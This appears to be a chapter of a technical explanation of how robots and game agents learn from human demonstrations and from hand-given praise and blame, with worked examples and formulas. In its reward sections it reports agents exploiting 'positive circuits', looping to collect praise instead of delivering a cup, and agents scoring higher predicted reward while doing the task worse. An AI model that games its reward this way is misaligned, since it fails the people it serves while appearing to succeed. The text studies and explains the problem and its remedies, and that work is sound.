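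Pauses are harder to classify because waiting and inattention look much the same in a recording, as a run of steps in which nobody presses a key. In the Playroom, setters took an average of 26 seconds to give an instruction, and episodes lasted an average of 55 seconds. A solver who did nothing for nearly half the episode was waiting to hear what to do, but one who stood still for ten seconds with the toy in her hand had probably lost concentration.

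Players are also idle so often that an agent can match much of their behaviour by doing nothing. If the idling proportion of 0.69 in the Playhouse data is a share of time steps, a policy that never moved would match the players on more than two thirds of those steps but never complete a task. At each step, the Playroom agent decided whether to act before it decided how, so it had to get both the timing and the movement right. An agent that acts too rarely may look as if it didn't understand the instruction when it has actually copied its players' hesitation.

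The SIMA Team had to deal with the opposite fault when training SIMA 2, an agent that keeps acting after it has finished its task. The team had cut most of the recordings into segments with one instruction each. A segment that ends when the player has chopped the wood, for example, doesn't show the player standing still afterwards. To teach the agent to stop, the team added steps with no action to a small set of high-quality examples. It also changed some tests to allow only a limited number of actions after the task was complete.

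A robot is easier to control if it stops when it finishes a task. A household robot that puts a cup beside someone and then keeps moving may knock it over or take it away before she can say anything. Demonstrators who hurry from one chore to the next could teach a robot to keep moving, even if they do every chore correctly.

### Mixed habits

The clone that matches the cup-droppers may drop fewer than 30% of its cups, depending on how the software turns probabilities into actions. The agent drops the cup 30% of the time if the software samples each action according to its probability, but never drops it if the software always takes the most probable action.

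A policy that always takes the most probable action avoids a minority's bad habits, but it repeats the majority's habits every time. Suppose 60% of demonstrators carry a cup with a thumb over the rim and 40% use the handle, which is the better grip. The policy will always put its thumb over the rim, even though someone who had watched the demonstrators would expect it to use the handle in two deliveries out of five.

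Averaging causes a different problem. Some policies output a single movement and are trained to minimise the squared distance between it and the recorded one, so their best output is the mean of the recorded movements. If half the demonstrators pass a sofa one metre to the left of its centre and half pass one metre to the right, the mean path goes through the sofa, and the clone hits it even though every demonstrator avoided it.

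The Playroom agent is designed to avoid blending different players' behaviour. To turn its view, it divides the screen into nine squares, picks one, divides that into nine more, and so on, so it can give high probability to squares on the left and right and almost none to those in between. It also makes some choices depend on others, so that it doesn't combine one player's way of walking with another's way of looking.

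Even a policy that can represent both routes round the sofa has to stick to one. A person decides once which way to go, but a policy that samples 15 times a second could keep switching between left and right. Information about its recent movements helps because the policy can then give left a higher probability after it has already gone left.

The mix of methods may also be why the café crowd's recordings made ALOHA worse at getting jelly beans from the dispenser. Collecting demonstrations of only one method would make the data easier to copy, but the robot would have no alternative when that method failed. Later training on people's preferences is one way to keep several methods in the data and still favour one.

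### Cues that merely accompany an action

A clone can learn to predict the right action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the light is in the camera's view, a clone can predict braking very accurately from the light alone and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When the clone drives by itself, no human presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop.

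*Causal confusion* occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies an action in the recordings but doesn't cause it, such as a light that is on whenever the driver brakes. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the light and the braking go together in all of them. Covering the light would help, so a cloned policy can drive better with less information.

The agent's own last action is a similar cue and is much harder to cover up. Suppose a driver keeps her foot where it is at 98 steps out of 100. A policy that always repeats the previous action will be right 98% of the time, but wrong at the two steps that matter, when she starts and stops braking. De Haan and colleagues cite driving experiments in which a clone given its recent history predicted human drivers' actions better than one without it, yet drove worse. They then reproduced the effect in Atari games by showing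 the player's previous action on the screen.

This complicates the advice to give a policy information about its recent movements. That information helps the policy keep to one side of the sofa, but it can also lead the policy to repeat itself. For example, an agent that has been standing still may continue to do so because its recent movements strongly predict that it will.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues first train a policy that can work with different subsets of its inputs. To find out which subset to trust, they then need information that the recordings don't contain, which they get by running the policy or by asking an expert what she would do.

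DeepMind found a related fault in a small test in the Playroom. The researchers collected 40,498 episodes in which people followed an instruction to put a particular object on the bed, and kept only successful ones. An agent trained by cloning alone learned to pick up a random object and put it on the bed. It had copied what every episode had in common, but hadn't learned that the choice of object depended on the instruction. Keeping only successful episodes did not prevent this fault.

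An agent can also learn to sound like people before it learns to refer reliably to what is around it. When the cloned agent played the setter, its messages averaged 5.7 words, close to the human average of 6.3. But when it named a coloured object, that object was in the room only 24% of the time, compared with 87% for people. Adding the auxiliary losses raised the agent's figure to 66%.

Task labels can introduce false connections too. For part of SIMA 2's training data, people played freely and described their actions afterwards. The SIMA Team points out that these descriptions have no causal link to the player's intentions. A player who wanders through a forest and finds a campfire may later label the recording "go to the campfire". An agent trained to copy the recording would learn to wander when given this instruction. In the team's setter-and-solver recordings, the instruction always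 comes first, which avoids the problem but takes two people's time.

### Small errors that lead into unrecorded situations

The cloning loss averages only over situations the demonstrators encountered, so it leaves out those that the agent's own mistakes create. One mistake can then lead to another. If the agent grips a cup slightly too low, the cup tilts, and the agent's next action is more likely to be wrong and may tilt the cup further.

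Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, and the clone makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step as long as it is in a situation that the demonstrators also met. In the worst case it never recovers from a mistake, so every later step goes wrong too. A mistake at the first step then spoils $T$ steps, a mistake at the second spoils $T-1$, and so on. Adding these up gives a limit on the expected number of spoiled steps:

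$$\epsilon T + \epsilon (T-1) + \dots + \epsilon = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2$$

If the agent always recovered at once, each mistake would spoil one step and the total would be $\epsilon T$. Take a robot that acts ten times a second and makes a mistake at one step in a thousand:

| Length of episode | Chance of at least one mistake | Steps spoiled if it never recovers | Steps spoiled if it recovers at once |
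|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (100 steps) | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 seconds (200 steps) | 18.1% | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 seconds (1,000 steps) | 63.2% | 368 | 1 |

If the robot never recovers from an error, doubling the episode from 10 to 20 seconds nearly quadruples the number of spoiled steps. By 100 seconds, more than a third of its steps are spoiled, even though it copies its demonstrators correctly 99.9% of the time in familiar situations. A ten-second demo of a robot is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do over a whole chore.

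The bound describes the worst case, and in many tasks mistakes are easier to recover from. A robot that misses a sweet can often try again from almost the same position. Clones can also handle some things that no recording shows. DeepMind removed every episode with an orange duck in the room, about 23,000 of them, from the training data, but left in other orange objects and other ducks. An agent trained on the remaining episodes could lift an orange duck almost as well as one trained on all of them. A new combination of familiar features seems to be much easier for the agent than a situation created by its own mistakes.

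Practice in the environment should reduce the problem, because the agent then trains on the situations it gets into. The results of interactive training in the Playroom fit this explanation. The training rewarded the agent for being in situations that looked like those in human recordings, even after it had strayed from them, and its success rate rose from 37.3% to 46.8%. But the training also gave the agent new instructions in new rooms, so the gain may have other causes.

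Recordings of people recovering from mistakes should help too, but demonstrators who want to look competent, or who get paid only for clips without mistakes, will tend not to supply them. SIMA 2's training data deliberately includes examples of correcting errors. People can also take over when the agent goes wrong and demonstrate how to recover.

### What the demonstrators' skill changes

If a clone copies its demonstrators' mistakes, better demonstrators should produce a better clone. The best-known test of this is Mandlekar and colleagues' 2021 paper *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. It introduced robomimic, a set of simulated robot tasks with human recordings. For several tasks, the team collected 200 demonstrations from one skilled operator and another 300 from six operators, two good, two average and two poor.

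One task was to fit a square nut over a peg. A simple clone of the skilled operator succeeded about 79% of the time. A clone of the six operators succeeded about 53% of the time, even though it was trained on 50% more demonstrations. When the researchers used a network with a memory of recent steps, the success rates rose to about 84% for the skilled operator's clone and 78% for the six operators' clone.

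The six operators were less skilled on average and also differed from each other, so the comparison changes two things. The result with memory suggests that much of the drop in performance came from the differences between operators. A network that uses earlier steps has some chance of identifying which operator's way of doing the task it is following. The less skilled operators' recordings contained useful behaviour that the simpler network couldn't use.

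That makes it hard to define a bad demonstration. The same recording may hurt one policy and help another, or help by itself but hurt when mixed with recordings of a different method. Grading recordings by how smooth they look, as the café researchers did, can't account for these differences.

### Removing demonstrations that hurt the policy

In 2025 two groups of researchers proposed judging demonstrations by what they do to the trained policy. Chen and colleagues, in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe a method called Demo-SCORE:

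1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task many times, and note which attempts succeed.
3. Train a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones.
4. Apply the classifier to the original demonstrations, and remove those that look like the policy's failures.
5. Train a new policy on the rest.

Step 4 can discard a demonstration that looks good to a person, perhaps because a skilled operator picked up a spoon by the very tip, which the robot can't do. Chen and colleagues report that policies trained on the remaining demonstrations had success rates 15 to 35 percentage points higher than a policy trained on all of them.

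CUPID, from Agia and colleagues, estimates each demonstration's effect more directly. It asks how the policy's expected return $J$, which is its average success over many attempts, would change if one demonstration $\xi$ counted for slightly more in training. Retraining the policy once for every demonstration would take far too long, so CUPID uses an approximation from statistics called an *influence function*:

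$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla_\theta J(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi;\theta)$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi;\theta)$, shows how changes in the policy's parameters $\theta$ affect its loss on this demonstration. $\nabla_\theta J$, which the researchers estimate from recorded attempts, shows how the same changes affect the policy's success. $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves, and so how far the parameters would move. If copying the demonstration more closely also makes the policy succeed more often, $\Psi$ is positive and the demonstration is worth keeping. $\Psi$ is negative if closer copying makes the policy fail more often.

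Agia and colleagues matched the best results on simulated robomimic tasks with less than a third of the demonstrations. They also found that CUPID could pick out demonstrations that taught the robot to rely on a misleading cue, so it offers some protection against causal confusion, but only if the cue leads to failure in some test attempts. If the dashboard light works in every test, or a person always sits in the same chair, the cue keeps working and the score stays high.

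Both methods measure success at the task, so they miss any harmful habit that doesn't lower the success rate. Suppose half the demonstrators carry cups with a thumb over the rim and half use the handle, and a robot delivers 95% of cups with either grip. The two groups' demonstrations affect the success rate equally, so neither method would single out the thumb-over-rim grip for removal. If that grip is a little firmer, and the robot delivers 97% of cups with it and 93% by the handle, curation will favour it. A habit that half the demonstrators had could then end up in every delivery, and the reported success rate would go up.

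The methods may also remove harmless minority habits. Chen and colleagues explain that a policy may fail at a strategy simply because the dataset contains too few examples of it. If 5% of demonstrators use their left hand, the robot may be bad at left-handed grips for this reason, and Demo-SCORE may then discard the left-handed demonstrations as unreliable. That could be the right decision if the robot has to work soon, but the robot's failures would be poor evidence of whether left-handed grips are any good.

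An engineer could add the harm to the score, for instance by subtracting points whenever the thumb touches the rim, and CUPID would then find the demonstrations responsible. She could only do this if she already knew that the thumb was touching the rim.

### Whose habits does a robot pick up?

Companies now collect footage from dozens of countries, and people in different places hold knives, fold clothes and hand things to each other differently. Robots trained on this footage probably pick up some of these differences, but there is little direct evidence that a trained policy carries the habits of particular operators, sites or cultures.

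The clearest measurement comes from the Playroom, where DeepMind compared how often the agent and human players used each word when acting as setters in the same episodes. The frequencies matched closely and were quite different from those in Wikipedia, so the agent had picked up the vocabulary of this crowd playing this game. But that vocabulary is a habit of the crowd as a whole and partly a product of the prompts, so the match doesn't show that any one player or group had a distinct influence on the agent.

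Evidence about movement is weaker. Some policies trained at the café picked up several sweets at once, as some of the visitors had. The robomimic study compared operators, but mainly by whether policies trained on their demonstrations succeeded. A more direct test would be to train separate policies on recordings from different people or places, then ask observers who had seen the recordings to match each policy to its source. If the observers did no better than chance, worries about policies copying operators' habits would look exaggerated.

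When only a few people supply the demonstrations, an agent can be expected to pick up their habits. In the Playhouse, the Interactive Agents Team taught its agent a new command, to clear a surface such as a table, with about one hour of demonstrations. Learning to handle a new object, a drum, took less than 12 hours. One contributor could therefore supply all the demonstrations for a task. If that person cleared tables by sweeping everything onto the floor, the agent would learn to do the same.

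Pretrained models may spread such habits further. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its recordings of play came with English text. It gets the other languages from Gemini and most of its movements from the recordings. A user in Beijing can therefore instruct the agent in Mandarin and get behaviour learned from people who worked in English. This hardly matters when the agent is chopping down a tree in a game, but it could matter more when a robot serves food or helps someone get dressed.

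## Rewarding an agent's actions by hand

Someone who can't fly a helicopter can still see when it is wobbling. She can train an agent by watching it and pressing one key when it does well and another when it does badly. Each press is *evaluative feedback*, a person's signal that an action or a moment was good or bad. The agent doesn't need a demonstration to copy, so a demonstrator's skill doesn't limit what it can learn. But the designer has to decide what the signal means, because a key press is only a number, usually +1 or −1, and doesn't show the agent what to do next time as a recorded action would.

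Suppose a robot is carrying a cup to a woman across the room. It takes a step towards her and she presses the "good" key. She might be giving the robot a reward, in which case it should collect as many rewards as it can. She might mean that this step was the right one, or that it was better than what the robot usually does. Each interpretation needs a different learning rule, and depending on the rule, the same presses can train the robot to deliver the cup or to pace up and down in front of her.

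### What "good" could mean

If presses are payments, ordinary reinforcement learning applies. A standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[h + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the person's signal, $s'$ is the situation the agent has reached, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ sets how far one signal moves the estimate. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and nobody praises a step, but it leads to a situation worth 5. The estimate for that step then moves towards 4.5, so the agent can learn to take unpraised steps that lead to praise later.

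A learner of this kind should also stop when the rewards stop. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, describe a toddler whose mother encourages her to keep trying to open a box and then leaves the room. The girl carries on until it opens. If she had been working only for her mother's smiles, she would have had no reason to continue. Ho and colleagues argue that people treat praise as information about which actions are worth taking, and that this information stays useful when nobody is there to praise them.

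TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", treats each signal as a verdict on the action just taken. Knox and Stone, who designed it, reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about where an action will lead, so the agent needn't add up future signals. It only has to learn to predict what she will say. In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum $w \cdot f$, where $f$ is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and $w$ is a list of learned weights. After each signal the agent corrects the weights:

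$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\,f$$

If the agent predicted a signal of 0.2 and the trainer gave +1, the error is 0.8, so the agent raises its prediction for this action and similar ones. It then takes whichever action has the highest predicted signal. A trainer who dislikes that action can keep pressing "bad" until its predicted signal falls below another action's, and the agent will then switch.

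People need time to react, so a signal often arrives after the agent has started another action. TAMER shares each signal among recent steps according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, each step lasted about 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that trainers' delays were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The step before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

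COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, treats the signal as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action is how much better things turn out on average if the agent takes it than if it acts as it usually does. Suppose that turning left leads to a successful delivery 60% of the time. While the robot usually delivers 40% of its cups, turning left has an advantage of +0.2. Once it usually delivers 90%, the same turn has an advantage of −0.3. The basic update is

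$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. A positive signal makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If the trainer's signals match the advantage, these changes on average improve the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge this way by having them rate a virtual dog. The same behaviour got better ratings when the dog had been doing worse before.

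A trainer who raises her standards causes trouble for TAMER. She may press "good" for a clumsy left turn on Monday and "bad" for the same turn on Friday, after the robot has improved. TAMER has one prediction of her feedback for that turn and has to revise it. Knox and Stone expected this and recommended learning methods that can adapt to changing feedback. Under COACH the two signals don't conflict, because COACH treats feedback as a judgment of the turn relative to the robot's current behaviour.

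### What TAMER's trainers achieved

Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, the trainers' agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. The closest method that learned without a trainer peaked at 50 lines per game after 120 games. Some methods that searched directly for good policies eventually did far better. One reached more than 586,000 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing by the 500th.

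Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent any further. Hand-given reward therefore produced a decent player very quickly, but the trainers' ability to judge moves then limited further progress. Such fast learning is useful for a robot that can break things while it practises, but the method is a poor fit for tasks where people can't recognise good performance.

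In a second task, 19 people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it could climb one. Over 20 attempts, their agents did better on average than agents that learned from a programmed reward, although the worst five trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the best of the agents that used the programmed reward. The four trainers with no computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

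MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, five behaviours, including following a ball. Each took less than two minutes to teach. The behaviours were short and simple, and the trainers were researchers who knew how the method worked.

### Cobot and its 254 trainers

The first agent to learn from a crowd's rewards was Cobot, a program with no body. It operated in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world, where it could start conversations and introduce people to each other. Over five months, Shelton, Kearns and colleagues recorded 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Cobot was trained to maximise its cumulative reward from this feedback, with a discount factor of 0.7.

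Users gave about 12 signals each on average, but most gave only a few and a small group of devoted users gave a great many. The average reward also fell over the five months, apparently because people got used to Cobot and stopped bothering to react. In a laboratory, such a fall would mean the agent was getting worse, but here the amount of praise was a poor measure of how well the agent was doing.

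Cobot learned what a number of users liked and adjusted its behaviour to them, which was only possible because it kept track of who was speaking. One user may like a joke that annoys another, and an agent that pools their feedback will average their reactions. A household robot has the same problem on a smaller scale if one person praises it for clearing plates promptly and another is still eating.

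Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues cite the Cobot work more pessimistically. They describe the results of training machines by human reward as "spectacularly disappointing", because the machines often forget what they have learned or pick up unintended behaviour that their trainers don't notice. They blame the assumption that people give rewards for a learner to maximise.

### More praise than blame

People tend to praise more than they punish, even when the agent is doing badly. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, people trained a simulated cook, and 69.8% of their signals were positive. During the first quarter of training, when the agent was at its worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals. Knox and Stone (2014) report these figures in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and add results from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents. Of these, 45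 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the 46 had Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game, and these eight also gave mostly positive reward.

The effect of a generous trainer depends on how the agent uses her feedback. Suppose she adds 0.5 to every signal. A TAMER agent that has tried every action predicts 0.5 more for all of them and still picks the same one. COACH's average update doesn't change either, although it becomes noisier. But if an agent accumulates reward until it finishes a task, an extra 0.5 per step encourages it to take longer. The bonus adds 7.5 more undiscounted reward to a 20-step delivery than to a five-step one.

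A TAMER agent's predictions of the trainer's feedback start at zero, so if the trainer gives a mediocre action a little praise, the agent prefers it to anything it hasn't tried. Knox and Stone found that choosing the action with the highest prediction gave enough exploration in their tasks, but they warned that it wouldn't if the trainer didn't know about a better action.

Trainers also adapt their feedback to the agent. When Knox and Stone had people train agents that weighted future reward heavily, most trainers came to give mainly negative feedback. One wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The bias is therefore partly a habit and partly a response to the agent, so the 69.8% figure won't necessarily hold for other agents.

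### What silence means

Most of the time the trainer gives no signal, so the agent needs a way to interpret silence. The original TAMER ignored it, because a silent trainer might have stopped paying attention or gone away satisfied. In later experiments with a small grid world, Knox and Stone updated the model at every step, so silence counted as a signal of zero. If each silence moves a prediction a fifth of the way to zero, three silent repeats of an action cut its predicted signal from 1 to 0.51, even if the trainer was silent because she was happy.

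In studies from 2014 and 2016, Loftin and colleagues found that silence means different things with different trainers. Some people reward good actions and say nothing about bad ones, while others correct mistakes and say nothing about good actions. Suppose a trainer praises 90% of correct actions, punishes 20% of wrong ones, and never praises a wrong action or punishes a correct one. She is then silent after 10% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, it is eight times as likely to be wrong as correct when she is silent. If she instead praises 20% of correct actions and punishes 90% of wrong ones, an action she is silent about is eight times as likely to be correct as wrong.

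Loftin and colleagues designed learning algorithms that take account of the trainer's strategy, including one that infers this strategy during training. These learned simple tasks faster than methods that treated feedback as a number. The approach assumes that the trainer is watching. If she leaves the room, a robot that has learned to take silence as approval will become more confident in whatever it does, even though nobody is judging its actions. The cautious fix is to count silence as approval only when there is some other sign that she is paying attention.

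### Rewards used as messages

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested directly whether people use rewards to reinforce behaviour or to communicate. Participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog was supposed to walk up the left side and along the top into a house, staying out of the garden in the remaining tiles. After each step, the trainer responded using a slider that ranged from an uncomfortable shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

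A dog that treats rewards as messages asks which behaviour the trainer is trying to teach. Ho and colleagues describe it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_{i} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a behaviour the trainer might want, and $f_i$ is the feedback she gave when the dog took action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Each piece of praise makes it more probable that she wants a behaviour that includes the praised action. Praising the same step ten times only confirms that she wants that step, so the dog has no reason to repeat it to get more praise.

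A dog that wants treats, by contrast, can earn more by walking in circles than by going inside if it gets a treat for each step towards the house and only a mild scolding for going back. A trainer who thinks of her dog this way should avoid rewarding such loops. In the first experiment, each of 39 trainers judged every possible step, and 36 rewarded at least one loop that they themselves indicated a dog would find worthwhile. One six-step loop, which went along the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20.

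The trainers' average signal was −0.03, almost exactly neutral, because the experiment showed them every mistake a dog could make as well as every correct step. So even when praise and blame balance overall, an agent can gain reward by repeating a circular route if the praise falls on that route.

Of the 39 trainers, 16 rewarded almost any step that kept the dog on the path, even a step away from the house. This makes the problem worse, because the dog can walk back and forth between two tiles and be praised in both directions. Perhaps these trainers wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first and the route later. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a shorter report on the first of these experiments, found only one trainer whose feedback looked right for a dog trying to get as many treats as possible.

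Ho and colleagues tested whether people would stop giving loops a net reward as the dog improved. They had 37 people train a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script, so it improved regardless of their feedback, and on the last day it walked the six-step loop. The loop still earned +0.67 on average. Among another 41 people, who first saw the dog perform perfectly for seven days, the loop averaged only +0.19, which was indistinguishable from zero. But they still rewarded the individual steps along the way, so other loops may still have earned a net reward.

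These online volunteers trained cartoon dogs, and a person training a real robot would probably notice it going in circles. In a third set of experiments, people trained learners that did exploit loops, as well as learners that read rewards as messages. Ho and colleagues report the same strong bias towards communication across all three sets. A robot built to read feedback the way people mean it would need a good model of how people express themselves, including their silences. With a wrong model, it would misinterpret the feedback in other ways.

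### When a loop pays better than the goal

Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total a *positive circuit*. A small example shows when one becomes a problem. The robot is five steps from the woman who wants her cup. She gives +1 for each step forward, and the task ends when the cup arrives. If the robot steps back, she gives −0.5. It can deliver the cup, or it can step forward and back for ever. With discount factor $\gamma$, the two choices are worth

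$$V_{\text{path}} = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 = \frac{1-\gamma^5}{1-\gamma}$$

$$V_{\text{loop}} = 1 - 0.5\gamma + \gamma^2 - 0.5\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{1 - 0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

| Discount factor | Deliver the cup | Step forward and back for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.96 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 25.4 |

The robot delivers the cup if the discount factor is below about 0.94. Above that, the loop earns more reward than the path, so a robot that maximises reward never delivers the cup, even though the woman has praised every correct step and punished every wrong one.

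She could try to fix this with a bigger reward at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last step would have to earn more than 22 points to make delivery better than the loop, so she would have to press the key 23 times as the cup arrived. With a discount factor of 1, no finite reward is enough, because the loop's total grows without limit. Punishing the backward step more would be easier. If that step scores −1 or lower, the loop no longer gains points at a discount factor of 1, but she would have to know that this was needed, and a real room contains many more loops than this one.

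The discount factor applies per step, so its effect also depends on how long a step lasts. Knox and Stone noticed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that everyone who had trained agents on human reward had chosen unusually heavy discounting, which avoided the worst of the problem before anyone had explained it. The one apparent exception used a discount factor of 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

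### Two remedies and what they cost

Knox and Stone recruited people through Mechanical Turk to test the effect of discounting. These trainers taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each trainer got an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and agents with higher factors reached the water less often. Knox and Stone then examined the reward models learned from 42 trainers and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of them (83.3%). Even among trainers who had punished more than they praised, half had created one.

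They also reused the signals of the 19 people who had trained the car between the hills. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 sets of signals led to the worst possible performance, and with a factor of 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents were earning more predicted human reward than before while doing the task worse.

One remedy is to discount future rewards heavily, which TAMER takes to its limit with a discount factor of 0. The agent then chooses each action only by the next signal it expects, so the rewards it could collect later by repeating a loop don't affect its choice. The drawback is that the trainer has to manage every step, and the agent learns which actions she wants but not the goal they serve. If it has been trained to bring her a cup and a chair blocks its usual route, it can't work out another way to reach her because it never learned that she was supposed to get the cup.

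The other remedy is to let the task continue. When the robot reaches the goal, the software returns it to the start and counts the reward it receives from then on as a result of reaching the goal. The robot therefore keeps receiving praise after it arrives. In the cup example, with a discount factor of 0.99, five praised steps repeated forever are worth 100, while the loop is still worth 25.4. A uniform bonus is also harmless here, since it raises the value of every policy by the same amount.

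Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Agents with any discount factor below 1 now did about equally well, and those trained at 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. These far-sighted agents had also learned something about the goal. Nineteen of them had mastered the best route, and when the researchers tested these from ten cells off it, 18 could find the water from all ten. When the researchers blocked the route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of the 14 successful agents trained at 0.9 did so, and none of those trained at 0 or 0.7 did.

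This remedy also has limits. A trainer who gives +1 for every step along the path, in either direction, makes walking back and forth worth 100 as well, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal. The good results came from an agent that could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which isn't possible for a robot in a house. Knox and Stone also tried an agent that mostly considered places near where it already was. This agent took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the agent that considered the whole maze. Since most feedback was positive, familiar places looked better than unexplored ones, and the agent stayed where people had praised it.

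Giving only negative feedback would remove positive circuits, but then the agent's best plan is to finish as soon as possible, whatever the ending. To test what happens when an ending can be bad, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer than the water. In the version that ended at either the pit or the water, the agent that was worse at maximising reward reached the water more reliably than the better one. They suspect the worse agent was less able to find the positive circuits. Better learning algorithms may therefore not fix the problem, since a more capable agent can be worse at the task when its objective is wrong.

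Knox and Stone recommend heavy discounting for practical use and continuing tasks for research. People who live with the robot have to choose between an agent that is easy to correct one action at a time and one that copes better with surprises but is harder to predict.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe to add to a task that already has a reward $R$. Their answer uses a *potential* $\Phi$, a number attached to each situation that says roughly how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from situation $s$ to $s'$ must be

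$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding an $F$ of this form to $R$ doesn't change which policies are best. For any other $F$, there is some task in which adding it makes the agent prefer a policy that is not the best one for $R$.

The reason is visible when the extra rewards along a route of $n$ steps are added up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

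In the total extra reward for a route, the potential of every situation between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potentials of the ends remain. On a loop the ends are the same situation, so the total is zero at a discount factor of 1. With a lower factor, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ on any endless route and on any route that finishes in a situation with a potential of zero. The extra reward therefore adds the same amount to every plan from a given starting point and can't change which plan is best.

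For the cup, $\Phi$ could be minus the number of steps left. At a discount factor of 1, a step forward then earns +1, a step back earns −1, and pacing back and forth earns nothing overall. The woman in the example gave only −0.5 for a step back, so no potential fits her signals at that factor. At 0.99, the two signals in the loop do fit a potential if $\Phi$ is about −25.4 at the starting point. But every other route from there would then also have to be worth 25.4, and her praise for delivering the cup adds up to only 4.9.

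Ordinary feedback fails this test. People rarely punish a retreat as strongly as they praised the advance, and many of Ho and colleagues' trainers praised movement in both directions. People also praise the same step less as the learner improves, so their praise depends on the learner's history as well as on the two situations. Asking trainers to balance rewards and punishments in their heads would defeat the purpose of letting ordinary people teach.

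The theorem also helps only when there is already a task reward, $R$. If the person's signals are the only reward, $R$ is zero everywhere and all policies are equally good. Purely potential-based signals would keep them equally good, so an agent that maximised total reward would learn nothing from her. Potential-based signals can speed up learning when someone can write down what counts as success. DeepMind's reward from raters' marks, which uses differences in a learned utility, applies part of the idea to tasks where nobody can define success.

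### Hand-given reward on robots in 2025 and 2026

Few robots now seem to be trained mainly through live praise and blame. Research on this method continues, but Erskine and colleagues' 2025 experiments used artificial trainers and no robots. A modern robot policy chooses many movements a second and has far more to learn than a TurtleBot following a ball, so one person pressing keys can't keep up. In the quick training method that Cadene and colleagues describe, people correct the robot's movements instead of rating them.

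People still judge whether an episode succeeded. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a large pretrained network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Part of its training used human labels of whether each attempt had succeeded. The company turned these labels into a reward of −1 for every step before the end, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large penalty for finishing in failure. The robot cannot gain reward by repeating a loop of actions, because every extra step lowers the total, and the penalty removes the incentive to fail quickly.

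Labelling each attempt once takes much less work than giving a signal for every action, but the robot then has to work out which steps mattered. The person also has less control over how the robot does the job. If she dislikes the way it swings a full cup past her laptop, she has no key to press at that moment, and she will probably label the attempt a success if the cup arrives.

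## Learning a reward from raters' marks

A reward model is a compromise between having people judge every movement and having them give one verdict per attempt. People judge a sample of the agent's behaviour, and the model, a network trained on those judgements, then scores everything the agent does, even over thousands of hours of practice that nobody could watch.

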